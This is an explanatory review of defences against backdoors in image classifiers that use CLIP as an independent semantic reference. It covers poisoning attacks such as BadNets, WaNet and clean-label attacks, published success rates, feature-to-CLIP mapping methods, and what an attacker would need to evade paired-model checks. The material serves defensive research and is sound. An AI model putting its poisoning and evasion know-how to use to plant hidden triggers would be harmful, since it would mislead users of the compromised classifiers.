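# Using pretrained vision-language models as a semantic reference for detecting backdoor features in image classifiers

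## What are backdoor features, and how does CLIP compare images with text?

In a backdoor attack on an image classifier, an attacker tampers with the training data or the training process so that a particular signal in an image, called the trigger, makes the classifier output a class the attacker chose, called the target class. The trigger can be a small patch, a slight distortion of the whole image, or an ordinary object. Users have little reason to suspect an attack, because the classifier does about as well on images without the trigger as one that hasn't been tampered with.

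One way to look for a backdoor is to compare the suspect classifier with a model that was not involved in its training, such as a vision-language model. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned images to score how well an image matches a piece of text. It can therefore score an image against any list of class names without further training. Here, CLIP serves as the reference model, providing an independent estimate of what an image shows that can be compared with the classifier's training labels, predictions or internal features. The comparison is reliable only if the reference model has no backdoor itself, performs well at the classifier's task and is unaffected by the trigger.

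### How poisoned data implants a backdoor

The standard early example comes from *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) examined the risk of outsourcing a model's training. They trained a detector for US traffic signs on data that included mislabelled signs bearing a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. For each of three stickers (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower), the resulting network classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

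Such training uses the standard procedure, which adjusts the network's weights until its outputs agree with the labels. If a patch reliably accompanies one label, it is a good predictor of that label, so the network learns this association along with the genuine ones. Ordinary images do not contain the patch, so the association does not affect them.

Two figures describe the result. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, define them as probabilities over clean images $x$ with true class $y$, where $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's prediction, $\mathcal{T}$ the operation that adds the trigger and $t$ the target class:

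$$\text{CA} = P[\hat{y}(x) = y], \qquad \text{ASR} = P[\hat{y}(\mathcal{T}(x)) = t \mid y \neq t].$$

Clean accuracy (CA) is the classifier's accuracy on images without a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target class. The condition $y \neq t$ excludes images that already belong to the target class, because the classifier would probably give them that label even without the trigger.

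Xu and colleagues ran the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour pictures in ten classes, and poisoned 5% of the training images. Without any defence, the classifier labelled 91.8% of clean images correctly (CA), and the trigger sent 93.8% of images from the other nine classes to the target class (ASR). A test on held-out clean images measures only CA. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, single-target attacks raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points, and they concluded that validation testing alone could not detect the attack. Judging a defence also requires both measures, because a classifier that guesses at random has a low ASR but also a low CA.

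### What the attacker changes

Where an attack leaves evidence depends on what it alters. A classic attack puts the same pattern on every poisoned image and changes the label. For example, a dog with a patch in the corner might be labeled "airplane" in the training set. The pattern can also cover the whole picture, as in the Blend attack, which mixes in a faint image.

In a dynamic attack, the label is still wrong, but the trigger varies with the image. WaNet, for instance, warps each image slightly. A defender who searches for one recurring pixel pattern may find none.

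Clean-label attacks alter images but keep their correct labels, so a person checking the poisoned examples one by one sees airplanes labelled "airplane". The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* concludes that defences therefore have to look for anomalies in a model's representations or training dynamics. It adds that these attacks typically require more optimisation, greater access or extra data.

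Clean-image attacks, by contrast, change only the training labels and leave the images untouched, yet the trained classifier still responds to a trigger.

The table gives the undefended results of Xu and colleagues on CIFAR-10.

| Family | Image altered? | Label altered? | Attacks tested | CA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | yes, same pattern | yes | BadNets, Blend | 91.8–93.7% | 93.8–99.8% |
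| Dynamic | yes, varies by image | yes | WaNet, BPP, IAB, SSBA | 89.7–93.0% | 94.9–99.2% |
| Clean-label | yes | no | CTRL, SIG, LC | 93.4–93.6% | 93.9–98.4% |
| Clean-image | no | yes | FLIP, GCB | 88.6–89.9% | 99.2–100% |

Clean-image attacks reduce accuracy the most, as expected when a classifier trains on ordinary pictures with wrong labels. The ASR column doesn't reliably show which family is most potent, because the poison rate is 50% for clean-label attacks and 5% for the rest. The 50% is presumably a share of the target class, which makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so it would also come to 5% of the whole set. Clean-label attacks also did much worse on harder tasks. Their average ASR without defence was 38.3% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 48.1% on a subset of ImageNet.

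Comparisons of this kind are possible largely because researchers share implementations. *BackdoorBench* (2024) ran 12 attacks against 16 defences in 11,492 pairings, and Xu and colleagues used its defence code where they could. But the shared test datasets are mostly small. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K. They also found that few papers tested clean-label attacks. Most defences therefore start with a strong result on CIFAR-10, which shows little about how they would work on a classifier in real use.

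### The backdoor as a feature inside the network

A classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations, and transforms that list layer by layer into a score for each class. Each number is the output of one unit, or neuron. The list is a vector, and changing the image can move it. A backdoor feature is a unit, or a direction in the space of these vectors, that responds to the trigger and pushes the output towards the target class.

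Gu and colleagues found such units in their traffic-sign network. Three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired if and only if the sticker was present. The backdoor partly survived after a user retrained the network's later layers on Swedish signs, with accuracy of 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on stickered ones. Multiplying the neurons' input weights by 20 before the retraining strengthened the backdoor, reducing accuracy on stickered signs to 45.1%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%.

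In newer architectures the feature need not sit in individual units. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied classifiers that cut an image into patches and pass information between them. For a set of image pairs, each a clean image $x$ and the same image with the trigger $x_t$, they averaged the change in activations at layer $l$:

$$r^l = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{(x,\,x_t)} (x_t^l - x^l).$$

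Since the images come in pairs, this equals the mean of the triggered activations minus the mean of the clean ones, and *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) uses the same quantity scaled to length one. That a trigger shifts the average is hardly surprising. Whether the shift drives the misclassification is another matter, and Karayalçin and colleagues tested it from both sides. When they added the direction to the activations of clean images at one layer, 93.7% of the images flipped to the target class. Then they removed the direction from the network's weights, so that the layers could no longer write anything along it:

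$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top} W.$$

Averaged over 33 backdoored models, the attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.8% to 82.0%. The exception was the blended attack on CIFAR-100, where the backdoor survived. The share of triggered images assigned their true class rose from 2.1% to 64.7%, still well below clean accuracy. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the trigger's damage to the image.

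In convolutional classifiers, a single direction also approximates many backdoors well, provided it is taken at the right layer. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) estimated the direction from 100 pairs and subtracted it from the activations of triggered images at one of five points in the network. For the WaNet attack, the correction worked best at the third point and poorly at the first two. In more than half of their configurations, correcting at the best point brought accuracy on triggered images to within 1% of clean accuracy.

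These results establish that backdoor features exist and causally affect the classifier's output. They do not by themselves give a defender a way to find one, because the main calculations start from images that already contain the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues say that their procedure is not meant as a defence. Without the trigger, the defender has a space with hundreds of dimensions and does not know which directions represent fur or wings and which represent a patch in the corner. An independent source of meaning might help tell them apart.

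### How CLIP scores an image against a text

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes CLIP as two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, called its embedding, and a text encoder turns a phrase into a vector with the same number of dimensions. CLIP scales both vectors to length one and compares them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

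Training makes the vectors of matching images and captions point in similar directions. Take a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ captions. There are $N^2$ possible combinations, of which $N$ are correct. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$. The contrastive loss, which Niu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BDetCLIP*, also set out, is then in essence

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{i} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}\right).$$

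The left-hand sum is small when each image is much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. Likewise, the right-hand sum is small when each caption is much closer to its own image than to the other images. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss, and training adjusts it along with the weights. Its inverse, the logit scale, is capped at 100.

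No list of classes enters into this, which is why CLIP can classify images for tasks it never trained on. In zero-shot classification the user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and computes its embedding. That embedding is a text anchor, a fixed point against which to measure images. The probability of class $i$ is a softmax over the similarities $s_i$ between the image and the anchors:

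$$p(y = i \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

Suppose an image has cosines of 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20 with the anchors for "dog", "cat" and "truck". These are close together and far from 1. At a logit scale of 100 they become 28, 22 and 20. Their exponentials, relative to the first, are 1, $e^{-6} \approx 0.0025$ and $e^{-8} \approx 0.0003$, so "dog" gets about 99.7% of the probability, "cat" about 0.25% and "truck" about 0.03%. At a scale of 10, the same cosines would give "dog" only about 50%.

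A high probability from CLIP therefore means only that one name fits the image better than the other names offered. If all three cosines were 0.1 lower, the probabilities would be the same, even if none of the names fit the image. High confidence also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a version of CLIP with no training on the task classified 89.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.4% for a conventional network. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers with ten classes, CLIP's accuracy was 13.4%, a little better than guessing, while the conventional network's was 95.7%.

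Other models could also serve as the semantic reference. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) introduced SigLIP, which has two encoders like CLIP but is trained to classify each image-text combination separately as a match or not, instead of comparing it with others in the batch. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) added captioning and other training tasks and reports better zero-shot classification at every model size. *ImageBind* (2023) extends the shared space to sound, depth and other kinds of data. Generative vision-language models take an image and a question and write an answer, so a defender can ask what the picture shows or whether a label fits. However, many of them use an image encoder of the CLIP or SigLIP type, so a generative model and a CLIP-style one do not always provide independent evidence.

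### What a detector judges

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean judging a training set, a single input or a whole model, a division that *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) also uses. A defender judging a training set has the images and labels and wants to know which examples to discard, which is the question that Xu and colleagues' method, CGD, starts from. Removing most of the poisoned examples may not be enough. Some of the models that Karayalçin and colleagues examined still had an attack success rate of 40% to 70% at a poison rate of only 1%, so a filter that removed four-fifths of the poison from a training set with a 5% poison rate could leave a working backdoor.

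Once the classifier is in use, images arrive one at a time and without labels, so the defender can compare each image only with the class the classifier assigns to it or with the activations it produces. Flagging a suspicious image is sometimes not enough. Ahlers and colleagues point out that a car cannot ignore a traffic sign just because it has a suspicious sticker on it, so some methods try to recover the right class.

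A customer who outsources training may receive only the finished weights. With no suspicious images to examine, the customer has to determine whether the classifier contains a backdoor at all. Jindal and colleagues note that detectors for this case usually try to reconstruct a trigger or analyse an encoder's outputs. Whether a detector finds the backdoor then depends on its assumptions about the trigger. They argue that methods that expect a small patch are likely to miss a faint perturbation spread over the whole image.

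## Why would an independent model disagree with a backdoored classifier?

A backdoored classifier might label a photo of a dog "airplane" because a small patch in the corner triggers the backdoor. CLIP, scoring the same photo against the same class names, should still rank "dog" first, because nothing in its training linked the patch to airplanes. A defender who compares the two outputs then has a reason to distrust the classifier, even without noticing the patch.

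This reasoning depends on three premises:

1. Independence: the reference model has not learned the same link between the trigger and the target class.
2. Task knowledge: the reference model knows the classes well enough to rank the true class above the target class.
3. Neutral trigger: the trigger is not itself evidence for the target class.

### What follows when a premise fails

Write $s_y(x)$ for the similarity between an image $x$ and the text anchor of its true class $y$, and $s_t(x)$ for its similarity to the anchor of the target class $t$. The reference model prefers the true class to the target as long as the margin $m(x) = s_y(x) - s_t(x)$ is positive. Adding the trigger changes the margin to

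$$m(\mathcal{T}(x)) = m(x) - \underbrace{[s_t(\mathcal{T}(x)) - s_t(x)]}_{\text{pull towards the target}} - \underbrace{[s_y(x) - s_y(\mathcal{T}(x))]}_{\text{damage to the true content}}.$$

The margin $m(x)$ starts positive because CLIP knows the task, and the trigger's pull toward the target stays small because CLIP is independent of the classifier and the trigger is neutral. In the earlier example, a dog photo had cosines of 0.28 with "dog" and 0.20 with "truck", a margin of 0.08. Suppose the target is "truck", and a trigger raises the "truck" cosine by 0.03 and lowers the "dog" cosine by 0.02. The margin shrinks to 0.03, but at a logit scale of 100 "dog" is still about 20 times as probable as "truck". If the trigger lowered the "dog" cosine further, CLIP might switch to "cat", which would still contradict the classifier's "truck" but would no longer give the defender the correct label.

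If the two models are not independent, a trigger can strongly affect both, so that both output the target class and the triggered image passes the check. This could happen without an attacker. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 ordinary models from the internet and found 315 "natural" backdoors, which are fixed changes to the input that reliably produce one wrong class. In one image classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels sent 93.8% of ImageNet's validation images to a single class. Tao, Wang and colleagues trace these backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, so two models trained on similar images might share some of them.

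If the reference model lacks task knowledge, the margin can be negative before anyone adds a trigger. The reference then disagrees with correct predictions, and it misses the backdoor wherever it confuses the true class with the target. False alarms are the bigger problem when there are many classes. A reference that guessed at random among a hundred classes would disagree with 99% of backdoored outputs, but also with 99% of correct ones.

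The neutral-trigger premise is the hardest to define precisely. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet photo can make even an unpoisoned classifier predict "tennis ball". CLIP would probably shift towards the same label, and it's not obvious that either model would be wrong. In *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) exclude such cases from their tests of PRISM, a defence that checks a classifier's predictions against a vision-language model. They do so because adding a dog's features to an image changes what the image shows, so "dog" is no longer a backdoored answer. That definition is fair, but an attacker could still choose a borderline trigger, such as the written name of the target class.

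Khaddaj and colleagues argue more generally that every backdoor defence must assume something about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels, and the trained classifier was then more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared. Nothing in such a dataset distinguishes the hat from any other feature that goes with cats. A defence that uses a vision-language reference assumes that a link between a feature and a class is legitimate if it also holds across a huge collection of captioned images. By that standard, a tennis ball is good evidence for the class "tennis ball", but a hat is poor evidence for "cat".

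### Where each kind of attack produces a contradiction

Classic and dynamic attacks create a mismatch between images and labels in the training set. If the attacker labels a dog "airplane", CLIP gives that label a low probability. Whether the trigger is a fixed patch or a warp that varies with the image makes little difference, because the mismatch is between the dog and the label. The same holds for clean-image attacks, which also depend on wrong labels. The drawback is that accidental labelling mistakes look just like poison.

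Clean-label attacks avoid this contradiction. CLIP classifies an airplane with a faint pattern over it as an airplane, which matches the image's label. To find such images, CGD, the training-set defence of Xu and colleagues, also uses the suspect classifier's loss, which is unusually low on triggered images early in training.

A clean-label attacker can poison training images that keep their correct labels, but the attack is only useful if the classifier eventually gives a wrong answer. The disagreement therefore returns once the classifier is in use. When the attacker puts the pattern on a dog, the classifier outputs "airplane", but CLIP still ranks "dog" first.

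Semantic backdoors fit the argument less well. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner et al., 2026) describes these attacks, in which the attacker adds images from outside the task to one class. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier might learn to label a group of unrelated objects from CIFAR-100 as "truck". These objects belong to none of the ten classes, so CLIP has no correct name to rank above "truck". It will still distribute its probability over the ten names, and it could well choose "truck" too.

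### Does CLIP respond to the triggers?

The most direct evidence for independence comes from the PRISM tests, in which Xu and colleagues ran 11 attacks from all four families on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the attacks had an average success rate of 96.4%. Zero-shot CLIP assigned an average of 0.4% of the same kinds of triggered images to the target class, with a range of 0.2% to 0.7% across attacks. The rate was highest for SIG, which lays a striped pattern over the whole image.

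CLIP would assign some images to the target class by mistake even without a trigger. Its clean accuracy in these tests was 86.7%, so it misclassified 13.3% of ordinary images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would receive about 1.5% of the images. CLIP assigned triggered images to the target class less often than that, which suggests that the triggers do little or nothing to shift its predictions toward that class. A stricter test would compare the same images with and without the trigger, but the published table doesn't include that comparison.

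The experimenters planted these triggers only in the suspect classifiers' training data. The result shows that common triggers do not carry over to a model that never trained on them. It can't show that a CLIP model downloaded from the internet is free of backdoors, an assumption the PRISM tests mostly rely on.

An independent model can still be a useful reference if it has a different backdoor. Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, paired face-recognition networks and treated low similarity between their embeddings as a warning. In some pairs, the two networks had different backdoors. With the threshold set so that 5% of clean images raised an alarm, these pairs missed 2.0% of images with a large trigger and 3.6% of those with a small one. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in both networks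 to evade the check.

Detection depends heavily on the threshold. When Unnervik and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 0.1% of clean images, many of the model pairs missed more than half of the triggered images. When they allowed 5%, even pairs with no backdoor raised an alarm on 13% to 31% of triggered images, presumably because the trigger damaged the picture enough to make two networks without backdoors disagree. Disagreement is therefore a reason to suspect an image, but it does not prove that the classifier has a backdoor.

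CLIP resists the triggers well, but defenders keep the suspect classifier because it is more accurate on clean images. Replacing the classifier with zero-shot CLIP lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by at least 70 points on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. In the PRISM tests, averaging the two models' outputs raised clean accuracy to 94.7% but left an attack success rate of 75.7%, probably because a backdoored classifier is so confident about triggered images that it outweighs CLIP. Defences therefore tend to use CLIP to check or correct the classifier.

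### How other defences compare

Many defences need no outside model. Some inspect the suspect classifier's weights or activations, on the assumption that a backdoor leaves a statistical trace there. CLP, for example, removes channels that are unusually sensitive to changes in the input, and LPP is a later version of it. Others change the input. SCALE-UP multiplies the pixel values and flags images whose predicted class barely moves, TeCo checks how consistent the predictions are under different corruptions, and REFINE learns an input transformation meant to neutralise triggers. These methods assume that a trigger responds to such changes differently from ordinary content.

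The table gives results from the PRISM tests on CIFAR-10 for three of these methods and for CLIP alone. The rows for attack families give the range of attack success rates.

| | No defence | LPP | TeCo | REFINE | CLIP alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 87.9–99.4% | 3.3–15.9% | 0.8–26.4% | 1.7–2.9% | 0.2% |
| Dynamic | 94.1–99.4% | 1.9–43.3% | 4.5–99.0% | 1.1–6.0% | 0.3–0.5% |
| Clean-label | 93.9–98.4% | 12.2–93.2% | 6.2–11.8% | 0.3–4.8% | 0.3–0.7% |
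| Clean-image | 99.2–100% | 9.6–69.4% | 50.0–100% | 30.3–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Average ASR | 96.4% | 28.8% | 29.5% | 14.3% | 0.4% |
| Average CA | 92.0% | 89.3% | 86.3% | 86.9% | 86.7% |

The gap is widest on GCB, a clean-image attack that uses features of natural images as triggers. Seven of the eight conventional defences in the study left its success rate at 100%, and LPP, the eighth, reduced it only to 69.4%. However, these results come from a paper proposing a competing defence, and its summary is harsher than its results support. It describes SCALE-UP as failing completely on clean-image attacks, but SCALE-UP reduced the success rate of FLIP, the other clean-image attack in the study, to 0.1%.

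Inspecting a classifier's weights cannot reveal every backdoor, even in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one, yet misclassifies any input after a slight change that only the holder of a secret key can compute. An independent model has a better chance of exposing such a backdoor once a triggered image arrives, because it should still recognise a slightly altered dog photo as a dog.

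These methods have an advantage when CLIP can't recognize the classes, because none of them needs an outside model that can do the task. Defenders can also use weight inspection to repair a classifier before anyone has seen a triggered image.

A small set of trusted, correctly labelled images from the task supplies knowledge that CLIP may lack. However, it is hard to be sure the images are clean, and even clean images don't guarantee that a defence will work. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* tested two defences that use such images, with 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data. Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons and retrains the rest, left an average attack success rate of 75.8%. Neural Attention Distillation reduced the rate to 5.3%, but clean accuracy dropped from 94.2% to 83.5%.

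Defenders can also build a reference from the suspect data itself. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces DBD, in which the defender first discards the labels and trains an image encoder by self-supervised learning, which teaches it to recognise altered versions of the same picture. The encoder places poisoned images near their true class instead of the target class. The defender then trains a classifier on the frozen encoder, keeps the labels that fit best, and fine-tunes the whole network with the other images unlabelled. In ASD, a related method, the defender starts with ten clean images per class and gradually enlarges the set of trusted labels.

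Both methods require full control of training. The reference learns from the task's own images, so it avoids the domain gap, which is the lack of specialised knowledge that a general model such as CLIP can have. But it was also trained on every trigger in the data, which makes it less independent. Huang and colleagues argue that the heavy image alterations in self-supervised training destroy the trigger patterns. Xu and colleagues, in the CGD paper, object that discarding labels does little against clean-label attacks.

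The published results conflict. In the ASD paper's CIFAR-10 tests, DBD left an attack success rate of 100% for IAB and 0.7% for Blend. Xu and colleagues, testing CGD, found the reverse, with 0.0% for IAB and 100% for Blend. ASD averaged 1.1% in its own paper and 45.7% in theirs, over a different set of attacks. These differences suggest that set-up and implementation matter as much as the method. Running times are easier to compare. DBD took more than four times as long as ASD on CIFAR-10 and about eight times as long on an ImageNet subset.

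The most demanding alternative is to use a pool of trusted models. Berta and colleagues imagine a consumer protection authority that orders a classifier from a training service and wants to check whether the service added a semantic backdoor. The authority supplies the clean dataset and knows the training recipe, so it can train its own pool of 14 clean and 14 poisoned models. It then measures how far the delivered model's outputs are from the clean models' outputs, and uses the whole pool to set the threshold.

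Berta and colleagues classified each of the 28 CIFAR-10 models as backdoored or clean by comparing it with the rest of the pool on test images, and they misclassified two. They misclassified none when all the models had been adversarially trained to resist small perturbations. They scored detectors by the true positive rate plus the true negative rate minus one, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. On the normally trained models, their method scored 0.86, and the best of four conventional detectors scored 0.43.

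The pool has two advantages over CLIP. Its models perform the task as well as the suspect classifier does, and a defender can use them to test the whole classifier before finding a triggered image, even if the trigger is an object that no class name covers. But few customers have both a dataset they know to be clean and the means to train 28 models on it. CLIP needs only the class names, and it can check a single image.

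## How can a classifier's features be mapped into CLIP's space?

Comparing a classifier's prediction with CLIP's can show that the two models disagree about an image, but not which of the classifier's internal features produced its prediction. To find that out, a defender needs a way to describe the features in words. A defender can do this with CLIP's image embeddings because its image and text encoders were trained together. An ordinary classifier has no text encoder, and its features have no obvious relation to CLIP's. The number of features can also differ. ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, represents an image with 2,048 numbers, while the CLIP model ViT-B/16 uses 512.

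*Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei et al., 2023) found that a very simple function can translate between a classifier's feature space and CLIP's. The method is called Text-to-Concept.

### Fitting the map

Both models stay frozen throughout. Each image $x$ goes through the classifier, which gives a feature vector $f(x)$, and through CLIP's image encoder, which gives an embedding $E_{\text{img}}(x)$. Moayeri and colleagues then look for the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ that best predict the embedding from the features:

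$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \left\lVert W f(x) + b - E_{\text{img}}(x) \right\rVert_2^2.$$

An affine map $Wf(x)+b$ predicts each of the 512 numbers in a CLIP embedding as a weighted sum of the classifier's features $f(x)$ plus a constant. Fitting it amounts to running 512 linear regressions with the same inputs, which requires images but no labels or captions.

The map is kept affine so that it can only recombine what the classifier's features already contain. A deep network in place of $W$ might learn to recognise objects by itself, so its success would be weak evidence about the classifier.

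Moayeri and colleagues fitted their maps on the training images of ImageNet-1K, about 1.3 million photos in a thousand classes. The classifiers included ordinary and adversarially trained ResNets, three families of supervised vision transformers (Swin, DeiT and ConViT), and networks trained on ImageNet without labels. Six passes over the data were enough, provided that the features were first rescaled to a common variance. Much less data may be enough, since a random fifth of the images gave roughly the same accuracy as the full set in a test that used another ImageNet network as the target instead of CLIP.

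Moayeri and colleagues judged the fit by two measures. The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the target's features that the map predicts, and it exceeded 0.6 for many pairs of models. Retained accuracy is the accuracy of the target model's output layer on the mapped features, divided by its accuracy on the target's own features. Retained accuracy was high for many maps into CLIP and much lower for maps out of CLIP. They attribute the lower values to CLIP's small number of dimensions, which gives the regression fewer inputs.

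One alternative is to train the map to place each image's features near the text anchor of the correct class. This requires labels, and the map can discard information that doesn't help separate those classes. The regression on image embeddings was about 5% less accurate than this alternative on tasks related to ImageNet, but about 11% more accurate on unrelated ones. The regression seems safer for a defender, who doesn't know in advance which features matter.

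### How well do the mapped features classify?

Once the map exists, the mapped features can replace CLIP's image embeddings in zero-shot classification. Since the classifier was never trained on text, good accuracy is evidence that its mapped features mean roughly what CLIP's embeddings mean.

In this comparison, CLIP had about 80 million parameters to the classifiers' 25 million, and the classifiers' training set was about 0.3% of the size of CLIP's. Even so, vision transformers trained without labels scored 85% on a task with 17 broad animal categories, such as "turtle" and "lizard". In a few cases, a classifier beat the CLIP model whose text encoder supplied the anchors.

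On digits, most of the classifiers did only slightly better than chance, and CLIP also struggled, though less. Telling a 3 from an 8 does little to help recognise ImageNet's classes, so the classifiers may never have learned the relevant features, and a linear map can't add them. Most classifiers beat CLIP at naming colours, but that test used only eleven plain patches, one per colour, which is too few to conclude much.

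Moayeri and colleagues also tested whether the map recovers an object's attributes as well as its class. They used RIVAL10, a ten-class set of ImageNet photos with labels for 28 attributes such as wings or wheels. For each photo, they computed the similarity between a ResNet-50's mapped features and the text for each attribute. A linear classifier given only these 28 similarities classified 93.8% of images correctly, compared with 94.5% for one given the true attribute labels. The similarities worked less well for detecting single attributes. Their average AUROC, the probability that an image with the attribute scores higher than one without it, was 0.8, and colours were the least reliable.

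### Building concept vectors from captions

The anchors in these tests are concept vectors, which are directions in embedding space that represent a concept. Older methods derive these vectors from example images, whereas CLIP needs only a phrase. A caption's wording can affect its embedding, so researchers usually put the phrase into several templates, such as "a bad photo of the …" and "art of the …", and average the resulting embeddings. For a setting such as "in a tree", Moayeri and colleagues also averaged over captions for every ImageNet class, so that the vector would represent the setting rather than any particular object.

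CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space even when they describe the same thing, a separation called the modality gap. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) describes these regions as two cones. Because the map learns to predict image embeddings, the mapped features end up in the image cone.

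Some algebra shows why this matters. Write an image embedding as $\mu_{\text{img}} + u$, where $\mu_{\text{img}}$ is the average image embedding, and a concept's text embedding as $\mu_{\text{txt}} + v$. Their dot product is

$$\mu_{\text{img}}\!\cdot\!\mu_{\text{txt}} \;+\; u\!\cdot\!\mu_{\text{txt}} \;+\; \mu_{\text{img}}\!\cdot\! v \;+\; u\!\cdot\! v.$$

Only $u \cdot v$ depends on how the image relates to the concept. The term $\mu_{\text{img}}\cdot v$ gives some words a higher score on every image, which can distort a ranking. The remaining terms shift all of an image's scores together, so the concept may be absent even when the cosine is 0.2.

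The correction that Canizales and colleagues use, which comes from earlier work on CLIP, is to subtract the average of each kind of embedding and rescale the result to length one:

$$\xi_{\text{img}}(x) = \frac{E_{\text{img}}(x) - \mu_{\text{img}}}{\lVert E_{\text{img}}(x) - \mu_{\text{img}} \rVert}, \qquad \xi_{\text{txt}}(c) = \frac{\bar{E}_{\text{txt}}(c) - \mu_{\text{txt}}}{\lVert \bar{E}_{\text{txt}}(c) - \mu_{\text{txt}} \rVert}.$$

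Here $\bar{E}_{\text{txt}}(c)$ is the average embedding of the captions for concept $c$. The text average used for centring comes from about 13,000 words common in image captions, and the image average comes from the dataset under study. After centring, a positive cosine means the image matches the concept better than an average image would, and a negative cosine means it matches worse.

When Moayeri and colleagues searched for images by concept, they instead compared each similarity with the average for that concept and required it to be, for example, three standard deviations above that average.

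### Turning output weights into words

The same map can help describe what the classifier has learned about a class. In the last layer, the score for class $k$ is $w_k \cdot f(x) + \beta_k$, where $w_k$ is a vector of weights and $\beta_k$ is a constant. Because $w_k$ has as many entries as $f(x)$ and points towards the features that raise the score, Moayeri and colleagues treated it like an image's feature vector. They rescaled it to the typical size of image features, mapped it into CLIP's space, and passed the result to ZeroCap, a captioning method that steers the language model GPT-2 towards text that matches a CLIP embedding. ZeroCap then completed the phrase "Image of a" with one word.

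They did this for all thousand ImageNet classes in three networks, and asked paid annotators to compare each word with pictures of the class. Averaged over the networks, the annotators judged 93.9% of the words to be relevant to the pictures in some way. They judged only 67.1% to describe the main object, and often disagreed with each other on this.

The gap between these figures is partly informative. In about a tenth of cases, the word named something else common in the pictures, such as "freeway" for the class "water tower". Such a word may point to a feature that the classifier associates with the class for the wrong reason, as it does with a backdoor feature. Other words were wrong, such as "swarm", "condom" and "square", the three networks' words for "poncho". A single word also can't describe a second, weaker association.

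### Mapping the parts of a vision transformer

Text-to-Concept translates only a network's final features. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) examines what the individual parts of a vision transformer contribute. A transformer builds its representation largely by addition, so the final vector can be written as a sum $z = \sum_i c_i$. Each $c_i$ is the direct contribution of one component, such as an attention head, which moves information between patches of the image.

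Their alignment method, COMPALIGN, fits a separate matrix $A_i$ for each component and trains the matrices together, so that the mapped contributions add up to a vector in the direction of CLIP's embedding:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i A_i c_i,\; E_{\text{img}}(x)\Big)\right] + \lambda \sum_i \lVert A_i^{\top} A_i - I \rVert_F.$$

The second term penalises any matrix that stretches some directions more than others. Without it, the map could make a minor feature of a component look like its main one. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the matrices are guaranteed to preserve the order of feature strengths, within and between components, only if each is a rotation or reflection multiplied by a scale factor that all the matrices share.

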